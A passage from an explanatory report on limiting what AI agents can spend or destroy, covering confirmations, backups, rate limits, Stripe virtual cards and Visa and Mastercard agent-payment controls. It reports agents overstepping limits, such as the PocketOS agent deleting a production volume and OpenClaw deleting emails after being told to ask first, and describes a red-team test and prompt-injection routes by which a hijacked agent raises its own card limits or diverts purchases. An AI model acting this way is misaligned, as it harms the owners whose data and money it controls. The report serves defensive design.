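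Confirmation works if the agent can't supply it. Crane suggests several forms, including typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing a name mainly protects against human slips, because an agent that can look up the name can also type it. An emailed link wouldn't protect the bicycle shop either, because its agent reads the mailbox. A message to the owner's phone is safer, but it has to describe the action in terms the owner understands. The PocketOS request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and someone who saw only that string might have approved the deletion, thinking it was a staging volume.

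Requiring approval for every request to Railway's API would interrupt the unattended programs that many companies use to install new versions of their software. Abdelwahab explains that these programs rely on the API to carry out requests without waiting for anyone. Requiring approval only for deletions would interrupt far fewer of them.

Separate backups limit the loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. With a nightly backup that the agent had no credentials to reach, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, instead of the three months missing from the backup it used. Restoring the data would still have taken time.

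None of this helps once an agent has sent secrets to an outsider, because a backup can't make them secret again. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise. They gave it a key to a GitHub repository they controlled. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive internal code there. The company could have prevented this by approving only its own GitHub repositories.

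### When a rate limit gives a person time to act

A defender of rate limits could accept all this and reply that they still slow an agent down enough for someone to intervene. How much that is worth depends on the harm per call and on the response time, meaning the time a person takes to notice the problem and stop the agent. Ignoring any initial burst:

loss before a person stops the agent = harm per call × calls per minute × response time in minutes

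For the accounting agent, assuming that the loop would otherwise have continued at the same pace:

| Response time | Loss with no rate limit | Loss at 10 calls a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $4,167 | $167 |
| 30 minutes | $25,000 | $1,000 |
| 8 hours | $400,000 | $16,000 |
| 64 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning | $3.2 million | $128,000 |

If the company were willing to lose $1,000, someone would have 72 seconds to stop the agent if it had no rate limit, and 30 minutes if it had one. Many people could diagnose a fault in half an hour but few could in 72 seconds, so the reply is right about this case during working hours. If the agent ran unattended over a weekend, it would spend more than twice what the real one did, even with the limit.

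The extra time doesn't help if nobody is watching. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that attackers stole a key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of model credits. METR didn't notice for weeks. If the theft lasted three weeks, they used an average of about $20 a minute, less than the accounting agent would have spent under a limit of 10 calls a minute. METR wasn't paying for the credits, which may help explain why nobody noticed sooner.

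An operator can use the limit as a warning, because an agent stuck in a loop will keep reaching it, while a healthy agent might reach it occasionally. Software can alert someone after, say, five minutes of continuous refusals, without waiting for billing data. At 10 calls a minute, the accounting agent would have spent about $167 by then.

Slowing an agent also helps when it takes many actions that each do a little harm. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to ask before acting, but it began deleting her emails without asking. According to ICAEW, an accountants' institute, Yue had to switch off her computer to stop it. She later explained that the agent had lost the instruction because her inbox was so large. Suppose an agent deletes ten emails a second and its user needs three minutes to reach the computer. It would delete 1,800 emails,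 but only 30 under a limit of ten a minute. The limit would have to count emails rather than requests, because many mail services let a program delete hundreds of emails in one request.

In the PocketOS deletion, one call did all the harm, so a rate limit could have helped only by slowing the steps before it. If the agent took 20 steps to find the key and use it, a limit of one step a minute would have given a person about 20 minutes to notice the search. But that person would have had to watch a routine task closely, and the same limit would make a 300-step coding job take five hours.

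Delaying the action's effect is much more useful here. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to undo it. A delay would be less reliable for data that people rarely use. If an agent deletes an archive at four on a Friday afternoon, the deletion becomes final at four on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office.

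## Virtual cards for agents: the case of Stripe Issuing

Railway's 48-hour delay lets a customer undo a deletion before it becomes final. A card payment also takes time to become final, but the delay favours the seller. The card's issuer, the company that provides the card, first approves an amount. This step is called authorization, and the card's spending limits apply only to it. The seller collects the money hours or weeks later, at settlement, and may collect more than the issuer approved.

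Stripe, an online payments company, issues virtual cards, which are card numbers with no physical card. An agent can enter one at an ordinary online checkout. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a travel-booking agent whose card works only at airlines and hotels. The card has a cumulative cap of $1,000 a month and a per-action cap of $100 per authorization.

### One booking, from approval to final charge

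Suppose the bicycle shop gives its agent this card to book a mechanic's trip to a trade fair, and the agent finds a room for $75. Under the procedure in Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, the payment runs as follows:

1. The hotel sends the card number and the amount to Stripe through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard.
2. Stripe checks that the shop's balance covers $75, that the card is active and that its limits allow the purchase. If any check fails, Stripe declines.
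3. If the shop has set up its own check, Stripe sends the details to the shop's server, where a program approves or declines the purchase.
4. Stripe passes the answer to the network. If the answer is yes, Stripe also sets aside $75 of the shop's balance.
5. The hotel later captures the payment, which means that it claims the money. Stripe deducts the claimed amount from the shop's balance.

The third step gives the shop the most control. The shop's program can compare the hotel's name with the one the owner chose, or refuse the payment if the agent has tried to pay unusually often in the past few minutes. By default, the program has two seconds to answer, which is plenty for ordinary code, tight for a language model and far too short for a person.

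If the program doesn't answer in time, Stripe approves or declines according to a setting the shop chose beforehand. Approving keeps the card usable when the shop's server is down, but it also lets anyone who can overload the server disable the shop's check. The $100 cap and the category rule still apply, because Stripe checks them first. Declining is safer for an agent's card, since the agent can usually try again later. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* describes another fallback, in public preview, in which Stripe decides by predefined rules.

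Stripe can also fail to answer the network in time. For some customers the network then decides alone, and it can approve a purchase that Stripe declined. Stripe sets no money aside in that case, but the seller can still collect payment.

### How a $75 approval becomes a $92 charge

Most sellers capture a payment within a day or two. Hotels, airlines and car-rental companies can take up to 31 days, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, so every seller where the travel card works may capture payment late. At capture, Stripe no longer applies the spending limits or the shop's own check, and it pays even if the shop has cancelled the card. If the owner finds that the agent has booked ten wrong hotels at $100 each and cancels the card at once, the hotels can still collect $1,000. The owner has to cancel each booking with the hotel.

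Stripe gives an example in which a seller gets approval for $75 and collects $92. The charge is $17, or 23%, above the approved amount but still below a $100 cap, so a program that looks for overcharges has to compare each charge with its authorization. If ten hotels each got approval for $100 and overcharged by the same percentage, the month's charges would total about $1,227.

Collecting more than the approved amount is called over-capture, and it is often legitimate. Stripe's *Migrate to the latest flexible payment scenarios* presents it to sellers as an ordinary feature. Tips are a common reason. Marqeta, which runs card programmes for other companies, explains that a restaurant gets approval for the meal, then submits a total that includes the tip. The network's final record replaces the approved amount with that total. In an example from Synctera, which provides similar services, a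 $10 authorization becomes a $12 charge that the issuer cannot stop.

A payments help page, *MasterCard*, describes a 20% tolerance for tips that US restaurants add to payments made without the physical card. To spend no more than $100 at a restaurant that follows this rule, an operator would set the cap at about $83.

A forced capture has no such percentage. The seller collects money without an authorization, or even after the issuer has declined one. Increase, a company that provides banking services to software developers, notes that card payments "do not technically need to be authorized". In notes for developers of HCB, a card programme, sampoder gives the example of food sold on an aircraft without internet access, where the terminal can't ask for approval. sampoder adds that HCB can't block forced captures and that they have pushed some customers' balances below zero. A seller that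 forces charges without good reason risks losing them in disputes, which discourages the practice but doesn't cap the amount.

Even without an overcharge, monthly spending can exceed its cap because Stripe may count purchases late. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes its spending totals as "best-effort" and mentions delays of up to 30 seconds. If the agent made a $100 booking every five seconds, about six more could go through after the true total reached the $1,000 cap, bringing it to $1,600. Keeping only $1,000 in the account behind the card should prevent most of this overspending, because Stripe sets money aside at each approval and declines purchases that the remaining balance can't cover.

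The balance can also be misleading. If a hotel takes a long time to capture the payment, Stripe may release the money it had set aside, and the agent can spend it on something else. The hotel's charge may still arrive afterwards.

In another of Stripe's examples, a hotel has approval for $100 and requests $20 more for room service during a stay. The shop can decline the increase. The request shows the additional $20 as its amount, so a program that compares only this figure with the $100 cap would approve a total of $120. The program has to add the $100 already approved before comparing.

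### Getting the $17 back

The shop can ask the seller for a refund or dispute the charge through Stripe, which passes the claim to the card network. The shop can't dispute an authorization, so it has to wait until the seller has collected the money. For an over-capture, it can claim only the excess, here $17. Stripe's *Issuing disputes* puts the usual time to a decision at 30 to 90 days.

The shop may not win the dispute. Some sellers' category codes allow over-captures of certain amounts or rule out this kind of dispute, according to Stripe's *Dispute reasons*. The networks also set a minimum amount for disputes, so many small overcharges may not be worth pursuing even when the seller was wrong.

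Stripe suggests letting agents file these disputes automatically. Stripe saves each new dispute as a draft, so the agent must also submit it. Drafts stay open for 110 days, but Visa's deadline for a dispute about a missing authorization is 65 days and Mastercard's is 80, so an agent can miss the deadline while its draft is still open. Nobody can correct a dispute after it is submitted, so the agent gets only one attempt.

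### Cards that close after one payment

Stripe can cancel a virtual card automatically after a set number of payments. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* explains the rules for a card limited to one payment. A declined request for $25 doesn't count toward the limit because no money can move, but an approved request for $10 does, and Stripe then cancels the card. Many sellers first test a card with a request for $1 or less that they never collect, so Stripe allows one such test without counting it.

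Issuers differ slightly on when a single-use card closes. According to *Single-Use Cards*, a help page from the card issuer Privacy.com, the company's cards close after the first successful authorization above $1. If the first request is for $0, or if Privacy.com declines it, the card stays open for another 24 hours so that the customer can try again.

A seller can still charge a canceled card through a forced capture. In Stripe's example, a seller gets approval for $15, Stripe cancels the single-use card, and the seller then submits a $5 forced capture. Network rules require Stripe to process it, so the card is charged twice, for a total of $20. The customer can dispute the second charge.

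Single-use cards mainly protect against theft of the card number. Someone who copies it from a seller's records after the purchase can't get a new authorization. A single-use card allows only one payment but doesn't limit its size, so it also needs a cap on each authorization. And if the agent can obtain a new card whenever the old one closes, it can make any number of payments.

### Shared Payment Tokens

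With sellers that support it, an agent can pay with a Shared Payment Token instead of a card number. This is Stripe's own token, and it refers to a stored card or other payment method. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the token works for one seller and that the agent's side can revoke it at any time. Visa and Mastercard also issue their own tokens for agents.

The token's limit applies later in the payment than a card's does. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* defines the maximum as the most the seller can capture, so a hotel with a $75 token shouldn't be able to collect $92 through it. Lago, which makes billing software, confirms that a payment fails if the token has expired or run out. If the shop owes the hotel another $17, the hotel has to ask for it some other way.

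A token's limits depend on its settings, and the expiry time is optional. According to Orb, another billing company, a recurring token can pay several charges up to its maximum, and a business can raise the maximum when the token runs out. A recurring token for $1,000 could therefore pay for one large order or many small ones that nobody reviews.

In Stripe's procedure, the agent sets the token's maximum to match the purchase total. If the language model supplies that figure, a web page that tricks the model into accepting a price of $900 also gets a token for $900. The operator can prevent this by having ordinary software check the amount against a fixed cap before creating the token. A token drawn on a Stripe card is also subject to the card's own limits.

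### What a merchant category code describes

The rule that restricts the travel card to airlines and hotels relies on merchant category codes, four-digit numbers that identify a seller's line of business. The seller's payment company assigns the code, largely from what the seller tells it. Each authorization includes the code, so the issuer can check it before any money moves.

But the code describes the seller, not the goods. The request in Stripe's example contains the amount and the seller's name, code, city and country, but not what the agent is buying. A hotel may sell spa treatments and gift vouchers under the same code as its rooms. Some codes are also very broad. Stripe's example of a suspicious purchase has the code 5999, which covers miscellaneous shops.

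Ramp, which provides company cards, blocks some kinds of seller instead of allowing only a few. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* lists 13 merchant category codes at which its cards for agents don't work, including pharmacies, cigar shops, betting, dating services, securities dealers and sellers of near-cash products such as money orders. These categories carry more risk than most, but blocking them prevents harmless purchases, such as toothpaste from a pharmacy, and still lets the agent buy cigarettes from a supermarket. A hijacked agent could also buy a supermarket gift card and email the card's code to the attacker, who could use it nearly as easily as cash.

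Sellers can also have the wrong code, by mistake or because they misdescribed their business. An online casino with a software shop's code would pass Ramp's block on betting. A list of allowed categories is harder to get around, since the casino would need a false code that is on the list, but it also blocks any honest hotel whose code is wrongly set to a category that isn't.

Ramp's treatment of subscriptions is more precise. One of its blocked merchant category codes covers direct marketers that sell subscriptions, but a software company that charges monthly may have a different code. Ramp also doesn't support charges that a seller starts later from stored card details, whatever the seller's code.

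An operator who knows exactly where the agent should shop can limit payments to that seller. Stripe is testing controls that use a seller's individual identifier, and the shop's own program can already compare names. This would stop the agent from paying the wrong hotel, but it could still book the wrong room at the right one.

On Stripe, an amount limit of $40 a week on fast food does not restrict spending in other categories. To confine the card to fast food, the operator also has to allow only that category.

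### When the agent can raise its own limit

A program with the right key can change a Stripe card's limit in a single request. If the shop's agent holds such a key, it can raise the $100 cap and then book a $900 room. An operator may grant this power by accident. Stripe suggests letting an agent freeze the card when it detects a suspicious purchase. The request that freezes a card goes to the same address as the request that raises its limit, so the operator should check whether a key that permits one also permits the other.

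Some connectors, which give a language model tools for another company's service, openly include this power. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* lists tools that create cards, reveal their full numbers, change their spending limits and unpause them. An agent with these tools could resume spending after its owner had paused the card. Naive, whose product uses Stripe's cards, also gives agents tools to create cardholders and cards. In its example, a single command creates the card and sets its spending limit.

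Stripe's own connector is more restrictive. The card functions listed in Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* only read data, although Stripe gives some customers access to functions that create cards. A person has to confirm refunds and outgoing transfers on Stripe's website. Stripe announced that in December 2026 the connector would stop accepting keys with full access to an account.

If an agent can create cards, a cap on each card doesn't limit the total. A cap on the cardholder, the person to whom Stripe issues the cards, covers all of that person's cards, but an agent that can also create cardholders can get around it. The remaining protection is a limit on the whole account. Stripe's *Issuing for your business* sets default limits of 25 new cards a week, $500 of spending per card per day and $5,000 a week in total. For an agent that starts with the travel card and gains more powers,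 they work out as follows:

| What the agent can do | Limit that binds | Most it can get approved in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Use its card | $1,000 a month on the card | $1,000 |
| Also raise the card's limits | $500 per card per day | $3,500 |
| Also create cards and cardholders | $5,000 a week on the account | $5,000 |

Without the weekly limit, 25 cards at $500 a day could spend $87,500 in the third case. Customers can ask Stripe to remove the account limits and to disable its default ceiling of $10,000 per authorization.

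Even $5,000 a week is far above the $1,000 a month the shop had in mind. The shop can set a lower ceiling by keeping only $1,000 in the balance that funds the cards, provided the agent can't move money into it. Recurring transfers into that balance, which Stripe also offers, would weaken the ceiling as automatic top-ups do. The shop could also ask Stripe to raise the default limits, but the request should come from a person whose identity Stripe can check, since the agent can send email from the shop's mailbox.

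An issuer's error can also remove a limit. The payments company Equals Money discovered that, from 8 January 2026, suspending a card had switched off its spending limits. A customer who suspended an agent's card and later reactivated it might have had a card with no limit. The company fixed the fault and began restoring the limits and checking for purchases that had exceeded them. An operator can guard against such errors by checking a card's limits whenever its status changes.

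### What a purchase commits the buyer to

Even if every one of these controls works and the agent spends exactly $75, the shop may still owe more, because a purchase is usually also a contract and a card limit restricts only payments. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

Subscriptions are the most common case. Suppose the shop's agent signs up for booking software at $60 a month with a twelve-month minimum and pays with a single-use card. Stripe declines the second month's charge, but the shop may still owe the other $660. A free trial can begin with even less notice, because the seller may only check that the card is valid, without requesting any money. By default, Stripe approves these checks if they pass basic security tests, and the shop doesn't see them unless it asks Stripe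 for access. Letting the card expire doesn't reliably end a subscription either, because Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards. The owner has to cancel the card and, separately, the subscription.

A non-refundable booking makes the agent's mistake permanent. If the agent books the right hotel for the wrong week, the shop loses $75, which is within the cap. A dispute won't help if the hotel can show that the buyer accepted a no-refund policy. The mechanic also has no room during the trade fair, and the shop may have to pay $300 for one of the rooms still available.

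The shop also can't easily call the purchase fraud. Stripe explains that Visa and Mastercard treat a charge as fraudulent only if the cardholder denies taking part in it, which excludes people who were deceived into taking part. Prompt injection is a harder case because the owner never chose the purchase, but the shop would probably still struggle to win, since the owner gave the agent the card. US law generally limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but only when the person using the card had no authority to use it.

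A deposit can commit the buyer to much more than the card's limit. Suppose the agent pays a $90 deposit to reserve 20 rooms for a cycling event, on terms that charge $4,000 for a late cancellation. Neither the cap nor the category rule stops the $90 authorization. If the event is called off, the hotel can bill the shop directly or sue, without using the card.

With some goods, the price has almost nothing to do with the harm. If the shop's agent pays $80 for counterfeit brake pads and the shop sells them, customers may get hurt and the shop may face lawsuits. Lowering the cap to $50 would only make the agent buy fewer at a time. To prevent such purchases, the shop needs a list of approved suppliers and products, or a person who checks the order.

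Stripe's consumer wallet, Link, requires the user to approve each purchase from the agent's description before it releases a single-use card or a token, as Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay*. Stripe plans to let users set spending limits and allow some purchases without approval. Skipping approval would suit small, returnable goods better than bookings or subscriptions, even cheap ones. Even when the user approves a purchase, the agent's description may omit a cancellation fee, either because the agent missed it or because someone has hijacked the agent. If a hotel booking has serious terms, the user has to read them on the hotel's own page.

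## Purchase controls at Visa and Mastercard

An agent with a Stripe card can buy anything the card's rules allow, because the issuer has no record of what the user asked for. If the bicycle shop's owner asks for a $75 room and the agent books one for $95, the payment goes through because it is under the $100 cap. Someone in the payment chain has to know the owner's instruction to notice the difference.

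Visa and Mastercard carry payment requests between sellers' banks and card issuers, so they can apply the same check to a purchase whichever bank issued the card. Visa's service for agents is called Visa Intelligent Commerce, and Mastercard's is called Agent Pay. In both, the network registers the agent and gives it a payment token to use in place of the user's card number. The issuer can also learn that an agent is buying. Lobo (2025) writes in *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* that Visa is assigning these purchases distinct identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them.

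### A purchase through Visa Intelligent Commerce

Under Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) and the registration rules that Visa publishes separately, a purchase runs as follows:

1. The company behind the agent passes Visa's certification and enters the agent in Visa's registry, so that Visa can later recognize the agent's digital signature.
2. The user enrolls a card. Visa creates a token for it, and the user proves their identity to activate the token.
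3. The user tells the agent what to buy and approves the instruction with a passkey, a credential on a phone or computer that the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan.
4. The agent sends the instruction to Visa. It must contain a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description in words. It may also contain a quantity and a preferred seller.
5. The agent shows the user some products, and the user chooses one. The agent then asks Visa for a payment credential, naming the seller and the exact total. Visa checks the agent's signature and compares the request with the instruction.
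6. The agent gives the credential to the seller, whose bank sends an authorization request through the network. Visa compares this with the agent's request for the credential, and the issuer approves or declines the payment.
7. The agent reports the result to Visa.

The two comparisons come from a product page where Visa still describes the service as in development. Lobo, a Visa risk officer, wrote in November 2025 that the network cross-checks each agent's purchase in real time.

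An issuer on its own could not compare the seller's request with the agent's. Suppose the user sets a $150 limit, the agent agrees to pay $139, and the seller requests $149. An issuer that knows only the limit approves the payment, but Visa can see the $10 difference. Visa describes this as a check on authorization requests, so a seller could presumably still collect more at settlement, as with Stripe's cards.

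Matching the seller is harder than matching the amount. The agent supplies the name and web address it found online, while the authorization request contains the identifiers that the seller's bank uses. A shop that trades as Fast Feet may appear in the request as FF Retail Holdings. Visa acknowledges that it needs a way to link these two sets of details. Matching that is too strict blocks legitimate sales, while looser matching may let the credential work at the wrong shop.

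An agent can also update an instruction, including its spending limit. The update has to state how and when the user verified it and with what result, but the guide lists the passkey's own data as optional. Unless Visa requires a new approval from the user for each update, a hijacked agent could therefore raise its own limit, as an agent with the wrong kind of key can on a Stripe card.

### What the seller learns from the agent's signature

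Online shops often block automated visitors, which would also block a customer's agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop tell approved agents from other bots. The agent signs each request with a private key that only it should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop's system uses parts of the request to rebuild the text that the agent signed, and checks the signature against that text. The check fails if someone has altered those parts in transit.

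A valid signature shows that the request came from a registered agent, but not that the user wants the purchase, because an agent hijacked by a prompt injection still signs its requests. Registration keeps out impostors, and a token that works only for one agent is of little use to a thief who copies it, but neither protection stops an approved agent that isn't following its user.

### Black running shoes, size 10.5, under $150

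One of the sample requests in Visa's guide is for men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with positive ratings and a purchase limit of $150. The agent would send the $150 as the maximum amount and put the rest in the description. Visa's documents suggest the following division:

| Condition | What the network can test |
|---|---|
| Total of $150 or less | The agent's request and the seller's authorization request |
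| Expiry time | The time of the agent's request |
| Seller | Whether the seller charging the card is the one the agent named |
| Category of seller | Nothing in the instruction, although the issuer can check the merchant category code |
| Number of purchases | An optional quantity and frequency, but no running total |
| Black, size 10.5, well rated | Nothing in the payment data |

If the agent chooses shoes that cost $165, Visa should refuse the credential. If it chooses a brown pair in size 9 for $139, both comparisons succeed, because a card authorization doesn't include color or size.

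When the agent asks for the credential, it can also send optional details, such as the product's name, the delivery address and the seller's refund policy. The agent fills these in itself, so if it misread the product page, it would probably describe the brown shoes as black, and Visa would find nothing wrong. A hijacked agent could buy the right shoes from the right shop and have them sent to the attacker.

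Even the amount needs interpretation. Shoes priced at $139 come to $158 with $11 of tax and $8 for delivery, so Visa should refuse the purchase under a $150 limit, though the user may have meant the limit to apply to the shoes alone. An agent that allowed for this by setting the maximum at $170 could buy a more expensive pair.

The seller check offers limited protection because naming a preferred seller is optional, and Visa's sample request leaves that field blank. Without a named seller, Visa can confirm only that the shop charging the card is the one the agent chose. A fraudulent shop that attracted the agent with fake reviews would pass this check. Naming a trusted shop protects the user much better, provided Visa treats "preferred" as a requirement.

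The lack of a running total matters when one instruction leads to several purchases. In another of Visa's examples, a user asks the agent to buy a list of school supplies for less than $100 in total. If the agent splits the list among three shops and spends $60 at each, every payment is under $100, but the user has spent $180. To prevent this, Visa would have to add up the payments under each instruction.

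In the guide's workflow, the user chooses the product before the agent pays, so a careful user would notice the wrong color or size. If the agent chooses alone, which seems to be the intent of the request for school supplies, the description limits the agent's choice only to the extent that the model follows it.

Visa's other controls for business cards can block payments in chosen countries or online payments above a set amount, according to its list of rule codes. A company can use these to limit what its agent may do, but they don't check what is in the basket either.

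### Mastercard Agent Pay and its tokens

Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay in April 2025. A purchase follows much the same course as at Visa:

1. Mastercard registers and verifies the agent.
2. Mastercard issues an "agentic token" in place of the user's card number, which the agent uses to pay.
3. The user sets permissions and limits, and can approve with a fingerprint or face scan through Mastercard's own passkeys.
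4. The agent's side supplies what Mastercard calls purchase intent data, which covers the contents of the basket, transaction limits and the period in which they apply.
5. The agent pays with the token. The seller and the issuer can both see that an agent made the purchase, and the issuer approves or declines it.

*Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments* (Fourez and Haymond, 2025) says that Mastercard ties each payment to a particular authorized interaction, so the user can see which agent acted and where it bought the goods. The user's limits also apply to recurring payments.

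In its announcement, Mastercard promises users "complete control over what the agent is allowed to purchase", but does not specify which data it compares or when a mismatch stops the payment. In a later description, Mastercard mentions programmable controls on individual transactions, which would suit limits on amount, seller and time. It presents the basket data mainly as evidence sellers can use to avoid or resolve disputes.

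The two networks also differ in the information they receive after a purchase. Basis Theory, which connects agents to several payment systems, forwards agents' reports of completed payments to Visa but has found no equivalent in its Mastercard connection. The difference affects the record of a purchase more than its safety, because the agent sends the report after paying.

### Signing the instruction

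Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, introduced a further piece in March 2026. Verifiable Intent is a format for proving what a user authorized, which Mastercard developed with Google and aligned with Google's own system of signed purchase mandates. The specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), is still a draft. When the user lets an agent shop alone, it works through a chain of signed records:

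1. The user's credential provider, which could be a bank, signs a record linking the user's identity and card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The user's device signs the instruction, such as a maximum of $150 and a list of approved sellers. The instruction names the key of the agent that may act on it and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent chooses the shoes and signs two records that last about five minutes. The network receives the payment details, and the seller receives the basket. A matching code in both shows that they belong to the same checkout.

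Each record is signed with a key named in the previous one, so an agent can't change the $150 to $1,500 without breaking the chain. But the signature doesn't show that the user understood the instruction. If the agent's software wrote $1,500 in the first place and the user approved it without looking, the record would prove that the user had authorized $1,500.

Under the draft, software can enforce conditions on the amount, the payee and the merchant. The product's name, brand, color and size only provide context, so the brown shoes would pass here too.

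Exact products are a partial exception. A related draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists allowed items, budgets and recurrence among Verifiable Intent's constraints. If the user had chosen a specific shoe by its product code, software could compare that code with the basket, but a request for any well-rated black pair includes no code to compare. The network also receives only the payment half of the agent's records, so the seller would probably have to do the check, and would lose a sale by refusing the order.

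Verifiable Intent has a second mode for users who are present at the checkout. The user reviews and signs the final basket and price, and the agent can only pass on this approval, which lasts about 15 minutes. This mode is better for purchases that the user can't return, because the user can still reject the wrong size. But it loses much of the convenience of an agent, and someone who approves ten baskets a day may stop reading them.

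### A budget shared among several shops

Signed instructions and caps on each purchase don't track total spending. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. If it spends $70 at each of three shops and then $100 at a fourth, the last purchase brings the total to $310. The card is valid and the fourth shop has done nothing wrong, so neither gives a reason to refuse the purchase.

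EMVCo (2026), which maintains common technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework for this problem on 1 September. It proposes "Intent Services", which would keep a shared record of what a user has authorized and let the companies involved in a payment consult and update it. The shared record could also help users with more than one card, because an agent holding both a Visa and a Mastercard could spend $300 on each if each network counts only its own payments. The service would have to reserve money before each payment, as token-budget software does, to keep two shops from charging against the same remaining $100.

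The draft was open for comment until the end of September, and nobody has to adopt it. EMVCo is considering a common marker for agents' purchases, but until one exists, a bank has to handle each network's own way of identifying those purchases.

### Partners, eligible cards and actual purchases

By October 2026, nearly 50 of Visa's AI partners were live, and the company expected to double that number in the coming months. Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said agents' purchases would remain "very small" relative to the company's business over the next year.

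Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by mid-November 2025 and for cardholders elsewhere soon afterwards. Enabling a card means only that an agent could use it, so the rollout is little evidence of how many people have let an agent pay. Mastercard has also completed live purchases in Latin America and the Caribbean, which shows that Agent Pay works there but not how widely people use it.

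The best available estimate of use is rough. In July 2026 Mastercard cited research that put "agent-mediated" purchases at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, which would make the average such purchase worth about half as much as the average online purchase. The figures cover more than Mastercard's own service, and "agent-mediated" may include purchases that a person completed.

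In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership to help developers and sellers accept agents' payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026). Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines the same month, with support from more than 30 companies. Mastercard envisions agents paying one another continuously, often in tiny amounts. No person could approve each of those payments, so a cumulative cap would matter more there than a passkey.

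Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first uses to catch on. Its controls suit these payments better than they suit buying shoes, because the payer often knows the seller and the amount in advance. If the bicycle shop owes its usual wheel supplier $1,200, the instruction can specify that supplier and amount, and a charge from another company or for another amount should fail. A fake invoice can still get through if the agent copies the attacker's company and price into the instruction and the owner approves it, because the charge will then match the instruction.

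### Who pays for the wrong shoes

Suppose a registered agent buys the brown shoes in size 9 for $139, under an instruction that the user approved with a passkey. The amount and the seller are correct. The user will probably bear the loss unless the seller accepts a return or the agent's provider offers compensation.

The networks' rules on authentication mostly determine whether the seller or the issuer pays for fraud. In an ordinary online sale the seller usually pays, but if the cardholder authenticated the purchase, the loss can shift to the issuer. Visa's guide describes purchases with its passkey service as eligible for this shift. The shift helps the seller if a thief made the purchase, but it doesn't protect a user who took part in the purchase, and the passkey makes it harder for that user to deny having done so.

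Disputes about the goods don't help much either. A cardholder can generally dispute a purchase if the goods never arrive or differ from the seller's description. Here the seller received an order for brown shoes in size 9 and sent shoes that matched its description.

A signed instruction might change this if it showed a breach that the seller or the network should have caught, such as a payment above the maximum. It would also prove that the user asked for black shoes. That evidence is more useful against the company behind the agent, because the seller may never have seen the request. Whether the company has to pay depends on its terms and national law. Mastercard lists ambiguous liability among the problems that led to Verifiable Intent, but the draft does not cover dispute resolution.

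US law protects cardholders mainly against unauthorized use, so the $50 limit on a credit-card holder's liability probably wouldn't help here. For debit cards, federal rules don't treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. How courts will apply these rules to software is uncertain, but a user whose agent starts misbehaving should tell the bank as well as the agent's provider. Federal law gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase, so a user who buys from a shop with a no-returns policy may lose the whole $139.

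In the EU, the Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund unauthorized payments and usually limits the payer's share of the loss to €50. A payment counts as authorized if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank, and a passkey approval probably meets that condition. The payer can also reclaim some card payments within eight weeks if the authorization didn't state an exact amount and the charge was higher than the payer could reasonably expect. A $139 charge under a $150 limit would be unlikely to qualify.

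EU consumers have a stronger remedy against the seller. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, they can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay the return postage. If postage is $10, the agent's mistake costs the user $10 instead of $139. The right doesn't cover hotel bookings for particular dates or goods made to order. Only consumers have this right, so the bicycle shop couldn't use it for a mistaken business order.

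### Visa's test of shopping agents

How often an agent buys the wrong thing therefore matters a great deal. In November, Visa (2026) published a benchmark that tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television or a laptop. Each model attempted each task three times. It had to find out what the customer needed through conversation, then buy a suitable product, or nothing if none was suitable.

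The models failed 42.8% of attempts, and 54% of those ended in a purchase. About 23% of all attempts ended in a purchase that the model should not have made or had not learned enough to justify, though some of those products may have suited the customer by luck. The best model passed 82.2% of its attempts and the worst 28.9%. Repeating a task often changed the result, and models passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time.

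If that 23% applied to purchases of $150 each, an agent making 100 of them would spend about $3,500 on unjustified purchases without exceeding the limit on any single purchase. The estimate is crude because the tasks were designed to leave out information that a real user might volunteer, as in the request for running shoes.

The benchmark tests the model's choices, not the network's controls. Visa plans to extend it to checkout, payment and ordering. Neither company's documents cite an independent test of whether the controls work as described. Such a test could check whether the controls block a seller that requests more than the agent agreed to pay, a credential used at the wrong shop, or a spending limit raised without asking the user again.

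## Google's Agent Payments Protocol and purchases within the limit

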